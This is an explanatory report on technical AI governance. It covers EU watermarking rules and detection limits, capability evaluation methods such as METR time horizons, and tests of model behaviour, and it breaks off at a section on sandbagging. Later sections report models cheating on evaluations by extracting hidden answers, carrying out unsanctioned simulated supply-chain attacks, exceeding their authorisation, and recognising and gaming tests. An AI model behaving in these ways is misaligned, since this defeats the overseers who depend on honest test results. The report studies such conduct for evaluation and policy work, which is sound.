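# Technical problems that AI governance needs researchers to solve, and how researchers can work with governments

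## What governments ask of technical researchers

AI governance is the set of processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. In the last few years, governments have begun to write binding rules for advanced AI. Many of these rules depend on measurements or tools that nobody has fully developed, such as tests of what a system could do if someone misused it, or watermarks that let software recognise AI-written text. Researchers who try to fill these gaps call their field technical AI governance. They work in universities, AI companies, non-profit institutes and state bodies, and they draw on machine learning, cryptography, hardware engineering and statistics.

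### A marking duty ahead of its tool

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm William Fry in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Hamit (2026) reported in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

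The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) points out that the Act names no technique and sets no performance threshold. What the Act requires in practice therefore depends on what researchers can show is feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary route to compliance published in June 2026, supplies some of the missing detail. Its signatories, about 190 by the end of July, commit to putting an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

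A text watermark is added as the model picks each token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, draws several candidates instead. It gives each a pseudorandom score computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens, then uses the scores to pick a winner in a small tournament. Readers don't notice the mark, but a detector with the same key can recompute the scores, which average slightly above chance in marked text. Anthropic says it based the watermark in its newer Claude models on SynthID-Text.

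Two weaknesses follow from this design. Where only one next token is plausible, as often happens in computer code, the candidates are identical and the key has nothing to choose between. And because each score depends on the preceding tokens, an editor who replaces one word also spoils the scores of the next few. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, put numbers on the second weakness. Suppose each score is 0 or 1, with an average of ½ in unmarked text and ½ + ε in marked text. An editor replaces a random share δ of the tokens, and each score depends on its own token and the h tokens before it. A score survives only if the editor has touched none of them, which happens with probability (1 − δ)^(h+1). The detector cannot tell which scores survived, so the lift it sees shrinks to ε(1 − δ)^(h+1), and the length of text it needs is roughly

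n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4 ε² (1 − δ)^(2(h+1)))

where z₁ and z₂ are constants that grow as the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses shrink. Take h = 4, the window reported for SynthID-Text, and ε = 0.095, the stronger of the two signals in the paper's simulation, and allow 1% false alarms and 5% misses. The formula then gives about 440 tokens for untouched text and about 1,250 once an editor has replaced one token in ten. Both figures are well above 200.

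The simulation used a detector that could answer "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". After 10% of the text was replaced, it recognised 24% of watermarked 200-token texts, compared with 90% at 3,200 tokens. It was inconclusive on two-thirds of the shorter texts. Delbianco and colleagues used artificial token distributions and a single tournament round, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not error rates for Gemini or Claude.

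Tests on real models give similar results, even before anyone edits the text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, it caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did barely better than chance, and 25% to 31% of the code samples matched character for character with and without the watermark. A stronger, trained detector exists, but they did not use it. Bonk (2026), *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reported on 5 October 2026 that OpenAI will mark code as well as text generated in the EU. The SynthID-Text results suggest that watermarks in code may be hard to detect, though OpenAI's method may differ.

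Whether marks survive editing therefore depends partly on the length of the text and what the editor does. Earlier studies that Nemecek and colleagues review found that marks largely survive light edits as long as enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing with a second model weakens them substantially, and translation generally removes them. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and generate rewrites of it can remove any watermark that preserves quality. The proof rests on those assumptions and does not show that every watermark is useless against casual copying.

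Image watermarks raise a different problem, false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues at the company Original Pictures Technologies found that the built-in detector for one family of image watermarks falsely detected a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. They recommend that verifiers check for the specific message the watermark should carry. Combining watermarks with fingerprints, which match a file against a registry of known files, identified 69% of the altered image copies in their benchmark.

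A market surveillance authority cannot use any of this to determine whether a given company complies. Outsiders cannot switch off the watermark in a deployed model to compare outputs with and without it, and they do not know how strongly it is applied or whether the company disables it for predictable text such as code. Nemecek and colleagues ask for matched outputs, disclosed settings, a shared test protocol, accredited auditors and detectors that work across providers. Supervision is also limited in some places. Sweden's regulator is assigned to check marks only until 31 December 2026, Dagens PS reported in *2 december* (2026), and the instructions for its successor do not mention supervision under the Act.

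In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) coded 49 American and European policy documents on watermarking, 43 of them bills or laws. They found repeated mismatches between what the documents called for and what the technology could do. Six of the bills did not define AI.

### What the field covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) gave the field its standard definition: technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. The paper distinguishes this from AI safety research, which aims to make the systems themselves safer, and describes three ways technical work can help a government.

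Technical research can identify a need for government action. Someone who tracks progress in AI video generation, for instance, can warn of a rise in deepfakes before it happens. Research can also inform a choice between options. American export controls on chips show what happens when that information is poor. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the October 2022 rules but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it sold very well in China until the US government tightened the rules a year later. Finally, research can make a rule enforceable, or at least possible to comply with. Watermark detection does this, as would a test method reliable enough for an outside auditor who can see only a model's outputs.

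The paper sorts the open problems by capacity and target. Capacities are things a government or another party needs to be able to do, and targets are the parts of AI development and use that those capacities apply to.

| Part of the taxonomy | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects on society | Estimating which dangerous abilities a test failed to reveal |
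| Capacity: access | Letting outsiders work with systems and data at acceptable cost to privacy | Opening a model's internals to independent researchers |
| Capacity: verification | Checking claims about development, behaviour or safety | Confirming a developer's account of a training run |
| Capacity: security | Protecting components from theft, tampering or misuse | Building models that resist malicious modification |
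| Capacity: operationalization | Turning principles and laws into technical procedures or standards | Stating which edits a "robust" watermark must survive |
| Capacity: ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development, use and impacts change | Tracking advances in video generation |
| Target: data | The datasets for training and testing | Finding copyrighted text in a training set of tens of terabytes |
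| Target: compute | The chips and data centres | Telling from processor activity whether a job is AI training |
| Target: models and algorithms | The trained software and the methods behind it | Automating the search for harmful behaviour |
| Target: deployment | Use in the real world | Measuring the effects of a system on its users |

The first four capacities apply to each of the four targets separately, and the last two apply to all four together. The list may be incomplete, and its categories may overlap.

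### Duties for the most capable models

The EU's duties for the most capable models depend more on missing methods than the marking rule does. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the Union market through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and meet a cybersecurity requirement.

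These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, it can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, which may include access to its source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

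The phrase "standardised protocols" is the weak point. Reuel and colleagues observed in 2025 that nobody had established how to do such evaluations comprehensively and reliably, and that for some risks no evaluation existed. When a model does nothing dangerous in a test, testers often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or whether they asked in the wrong way. A test of behaviour therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model might do. An enforcement officer who wants to call an evaluation inadequate needs some measure of what it missed.

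Many of the terms in these rules concern that difficulty. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Its result depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make the result misleading. Two common measures are uplift and time horizon. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

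A threshold is a measured level at which a duty or restriction begins to apply. Some thresholds are set as a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Testers with black-box access see only a model's outputs, while those with white-box access can also see its internal parameters and activations. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a capable model from acting harmfully or being used to do harm. Verification means checking a claim about a system or its training without relying on the word of whoever made the claim. In an audit, an independent party checks a developer's systems and practices against stated criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

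Three government bodies do much of the testing or supervision:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies their risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and works on voluntary standards.
- The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

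The table below lists decisions that governments face, or have faced, and the method each one lacks. Some of these decisions come from outside Article 55. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to report serious safety incidents. William Fry explains that how a new EU ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery applies to a general-purpose tool depends on whether the tool has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that in July 2026 the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with developers. Such a clause would let a developer consider deploying a riskier model if competitors had already done so. The Office said that this could happen only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence.

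| Decision | Technical question under it | Missing method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company mark its text adequately? (EU, Article 50) | At what length, and after which edits, can a detector still find the mark? | A shared test protocol that outsiders can run on deployed systems |
| Has a developer evaluated its model properly? (EU, Article 55) | How close did the tests come to the model's full ability? | A measure of what an evaluation missed |
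| Has it reduced systemic risk enough? (EU, Article 55) | How likely and how large is the harm, given the test results? | Risk models checked against real outcomes |
| Must it report this event? (EU, California, New York) | Did the AI system cause the harm, and how serious was it? | Common incident definitions and records that allow the cause to be traced |
| May it release a riskier model because a rival has? (EU code for general-purpose models) | How much risk does the second release add? | Measurements comparable across developers |
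| Are an image generator's safeguards adequate? (EU, Article 5) | How much effort does a user need to get round them? | Agreed attack tests with a stated level of effort |
| Which chips should an export control cover? (US) | Which specifications predict usefulness for AI training, including in large clusters of weaker chips? | Metrics that separate AI hardware from ordinary hardware |
| Did a training run cross a reporting threshold? (US executive order of 2023, since revoked) | Can a cloud company recognise the run without reading its customer's data? | Classification that protects privacy and resists splitting a job across accounts |

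### Where technical answers stop

Solving every problem in the table would still leave political questions open. Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", the reliance on technical fixes for social problems that are often about values, and do not claim that all the tools they list are feasible. One of them, in a talk also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, described the field as "strictly in service of socio-technical, political and other solutions". The error rates used in the watermark formula, for example, depend on a value judgment. Delbianco and colleagues accept 1% wrongful attribution and 10% missed marks because they consider falsely detecting a company's watermark worse than missing a real one. A government mainly worried about disinformation might prefer the reverse, and the formula can only be used to calculate how much longer the texts would have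 to be.

The aims can also conflict. Broad outside access to a model may make the model harder to secure. Hardware that reports large training runs would let a government see private AI development, but could also let it watch people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. Watermarks could also be used to track people. The published SynthID-Text scheme carries no information about the user, but a company that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text to its source by checking which key matches. As Nemecek and colleagues note, no outside test could distinguish separate keys from a single shared key, so a user who wants to know which the company uses would need an auditor with access to its key records.

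## Measuring what a model can do

The EU's demand for evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" assumes that testers know how to determine what a model can do. In a capability evaluation, testers choose what to measure, build tasks, try to get the model's best performance, score the results, and infer what the model could do outside the test. A mistake at any step changes the final score, but testers can't detect the mistake from the score alone.

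### Choosing what to measure

Testers often cannot directly measure the abilities that worry governments. For example, an institute cannot have a model help someone make a dangerous virus to see whether it works. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes testing component skills instead. In biology, the institute asks models more than 280 open-ended questions and has them write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It also gives them tools to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use.

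Construct validity here depends on how well the components represent the ability, and models do not always improve at all of them together. Models first beat biology PhDs on the questions in 2024, and by 2025 they were far ahead. In the plasmid tests, they could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but still struggled to finish a design, for example because they joined sequences in the wrong order. An official who saw only the question scores would have overestimated how much of the design work the models could do.

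UK AISI also checked its rubric for scoring protocols by trying selected protocols in a real laboratory. Grading models use the rubric to score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. The laboratory work supports the rubric as a measure of whether a protocol is feasible. Testing whether a novice could follow the protocol requires an uplift trial with human participants.

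In some fields, experts do not agree on the right answer. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, consider AI systems that help governments with diplomacy, sanctions and crisis response. States hide their preferences, nobody can observe what a different decision would have led to, and a government may want security, legitimacy and economic advantage at once. Defining success for such a test is partly a political choice. Pozniak and Sania suggest splitting the work into smaller tasks that testers can score, and leaving people to combine the pieces. Their screen of about 80,000 research records found only 12 relevant papers.

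### Building the tasks

A task needs instructions, an environment for the model to work in, and a scorer. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models carry out long pieces of work on their own. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 software tasks, each with an automatic scoring function. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR sets the length of each task. Software engineers attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the model, typically about four attempts per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, often because too few people had succeeded.

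Some tasks turn out to be faulty. In January 2026 METR (2026) changed or removed tasks from its earlier suite, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or a model could easily earn the points without doing the work.

Well-known public benchmarks have also contained faulty problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model must change the code so that certain tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so even a flawless programmer might have scored no more than about 84%. The error rate can't be extrapolated to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose ones that models often failed. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch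 AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Faulty problems matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

A benchmark can also be contaminated, which means the model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. The model's score then partly measures memory. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason, and asks others not to train on the rest.

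Leaving out the public tasks gives a rough check for contamination. METR (2026) did this in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model was also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can move the result, but the check can't distinguish that explanation from contamination.

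### Getting the model's best performance

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Testers usually give the model a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools, run code and break a job into steps. UK AISI used the coding benchmark SWE-bench to compare a basic scaffold with the best ones that outside developers had built. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models with the basic scaffold did not match what the previous generation had achieved with a good one. The gap had narrowed by the latest tests, though UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or scores were approaching the benchmark's maximum.

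In 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Two regulators could therefore get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. A legal threshold based on a test score would have to specify the set-up as well as the test.

Because set-up matters this much, test results are a lower bound on ability, and UK AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities. Chance can also hide an ability. UK AISI normally runs each task ten times, and a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 60% of the time. But someone who could make 50 attempts, and could tell when one had worked, would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. At the usual 95% confidence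 level, ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%.

### Putting error bars on a score

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tasks are independent random draws from the kind of work the testers care about. If p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 10 points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%.

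Real tasks are rarely independent. Benchmarks often contain several versions of one problem, and a model that solves one will probably solve the others. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3. The interval then widens to about ±17 points, and the 100 tasks provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

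Repeating the same tasks reduces the error only up to a point, because the choice of tasks is also a source of error. Suppose that, in the example with independent tasks, half of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and half from luck on each attempt. Ten attempts per task would shrink the interval from ±10 points to about ±7, and a thousand would hardly shrink it further.

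Comparisons between models are even less certain. If a second model scores 70% on a separate set of 100 independent tasks, the interval around the 10-point difference is about ±13 points, so the testers cannot be confident that the second model is better. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows the interval, since models tend to fail the same tasks.

These formulas cover only sampling error. If the scorer rejects correct answers, or the model has memorised some of the tasks, more data will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

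### How METR fits a time horizon

A percentage score means little to someone who does not know how hard the tasks were. METR instead expresses a model's ability in human working time. It assumes that the probability of success falls with the logarithm of task length along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled human takes to do the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

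If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not reliably do 12 hours' work. The horizon also does not measure how long the model itself takes.

To fit the curve, METR runs each model on each task about eight times and picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family (a set of similar tasks), so that large families don't dominate. To get the confidence interval, it repeatedly redraws families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refits the curve each time.

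The assumed shape of the curve matters most when a model is close to the longest tasks in the suite. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR also found that, until March 2026, its software mistakenly included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

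The table gives METR's estimates of how much other choices matter for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Reasonable alternatives lower it by up to 35% |
| Noise in the human times | A correction might lower it by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60% |
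| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Lowers it by 10% to 15% |

METR includes only the first of these in its confidence intervals. It estimates that 80% of individual timed human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks.

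Nguyen and Fithian question whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems, allowing the relationship between human time and AI difficulty to curve, and predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did. Tasks that took people longer were harder for AI overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it takes to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal steps on METR's chart need not represent equal gains in ability.

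### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the suite

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* how, by the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

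When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

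| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

All three treatments can skew the estimate. The standard rule counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, though the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a four-month doubling time for METR's original chart, and at that rate the gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

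METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based that judgment on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR could not have established it with its own test, and it relied partly on evidence from the company whose model it was reviewing.

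### How test tasks differ from real work

Even a perfectly precise time horizon would describe only tasks like those in the suite. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Much of his case rests on limitations that METR itself listed. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR based its human completion times on a small, unrepresentative group of people.

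Internal OpenAI data give the critics some support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate below half on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests that the agents' 50% horizon on this work is a few hours at most, compared with 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks under the strictest treatment of cheating. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

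Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap comes from task selection. Tests that a machine can score favour clear-cut tasks, so extrapolating from them overestimates what AI can do in messier settings. He adds that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated its own success rates and used different tasks from METR's. It also covers only a few months, during which OpenAI's agents still improved quickly. The evidence that METR's tasks overstate how well AI currently does real research is stronger than the evidence about how fast it is improving.

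METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR staff judged none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, though two kinds of task are limited evidence. METR also found that performance on automatically scored tasks was still improving exponentially.

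### Remedies and their costs

Some proposed remedies come from sciences in which researchers have struggled to repeat earlier results. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) cites a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction, and the effects were about half as large as in the originals. The paper argues that policymakers will face similarly unreliable findings about AI unless the field adopts stricter research practices.

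One such habit is preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before running an experiment. This stops them from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result afterward. Preregistration adds stress and makes projects longer, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. The added time is a problem for testers who may have only a short time before a model's release. Preregistration also would not have fixed the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement. METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating, and following it alone would have produced a single figure and hidden how much that figure depended on the rule. Evaluators could instead register a main analysis and a few alternatives, and report them all.

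Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also want guidance on sample sizes and standard errors, and more publication of negative results. They point out that AI researchers can usually collect large samples because most of their experiments do not need human volunteers. Large samples are much harder to collect for tests of long, realistic work than for short questions that a computer can mark, because each new task takes time to build and people have to establish how hard it is.

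Fuller reporting would take relatively little effort. To interpret a score, readers need to know the number of tasks and how they are grouped, the number of attempts per task, the scaffold and computing budget, how cheating was treated, and the source of any human baseline. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons alongside plots of how task difficulty varies with human time. But complete openness would undermine some tests, because developers could train on published tasks, by accident or on purpose. UK AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce a result from a private test, so they have to trust the tester unless a second tester gets access.

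Harder tasks make it possible again to tell strong models apart, but perhaps not for long. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as already nearly saturated. Tests with more open-ended tasks may take longer to saturate, but experts have to score them, which takes time, and experts can disagree.

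Human baselines become expensive for the same long tasks. METR usually collects about four attempts per task, so a 16-hour task requires about 64 hours of skilled work. A hundred such tasks would require 6,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, and METR could not use the times from failed attempts. Expert estimates cost far less but are noisier.

Field trials address the gap between tests and real use more directly. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose large panels of people who would use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe how they relied on the systems, worked around them or gave up. Such trials could show whether the time staff save with AI goes into checking its output. They need sponsors, many participants, and protections for those participants. Trials of dangerous abilities would still have to use harmless substitute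 tasks, which raises the same question about construct validity as UK AISI's biology tests.

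## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Governments also want to know what it tends to do, for instance whether it will deceive its users, exceed its instructions or sabotage work it objects to.

It is harder to prove how a model tends to behave than what it is able to do. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, that proves it has the ability. But good behaviour in a thousand test runs doesn't prove that the model will behave well in other circumstances, and a model can behave differently because it is being tested.

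Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gave opposite impressions of whether it exceeds its authorisation less often than earlier OpenAI models. One, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Later that month, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models in a simulation. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, put the rates at 29.2% of runs for a pre-release Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, since the tests posed different tasks, but an official who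 had seen only one would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

### A test for sabotage

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as generating training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second model played the user and made up the results of any commands. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model was working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone.

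Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. The two newer Claude models often refused to help, and said so openly. Souly and colleagues count the results as some evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but add that the test could miss a model that sabotages only when confident nobody will notice.

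### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. In the sabotage study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned in writing before acting and 12.7% when it did not. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 36.3% and 26.5%. The figure for GPT-5 was zero, but UK AISI could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was unaware of being tested.

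The rate at which models voice awareness of being tested can rise during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since found significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and the news site Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Even tests of the same model can give conflicting results. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more voiced awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while data from the testing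 tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic believes the Petri result is wrong.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models directly whether transcripts came from evaluations. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models each answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real task or measured performance. The transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers.

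The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

These figures depend heavily on method. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in the transcripts' scores, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues also had to assume that models answered honestly and that the question itself did not prime them.

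Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly distinguishes "metagaming", which is written reasoning about grading or monitoring, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. There is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Several groups whose work Li and colleagues review strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, and safety-relevant behaviour changed. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a frontier model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

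### Deliberate underperformance

Awareness of being tested can also undermine capability tests, because a model could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it.

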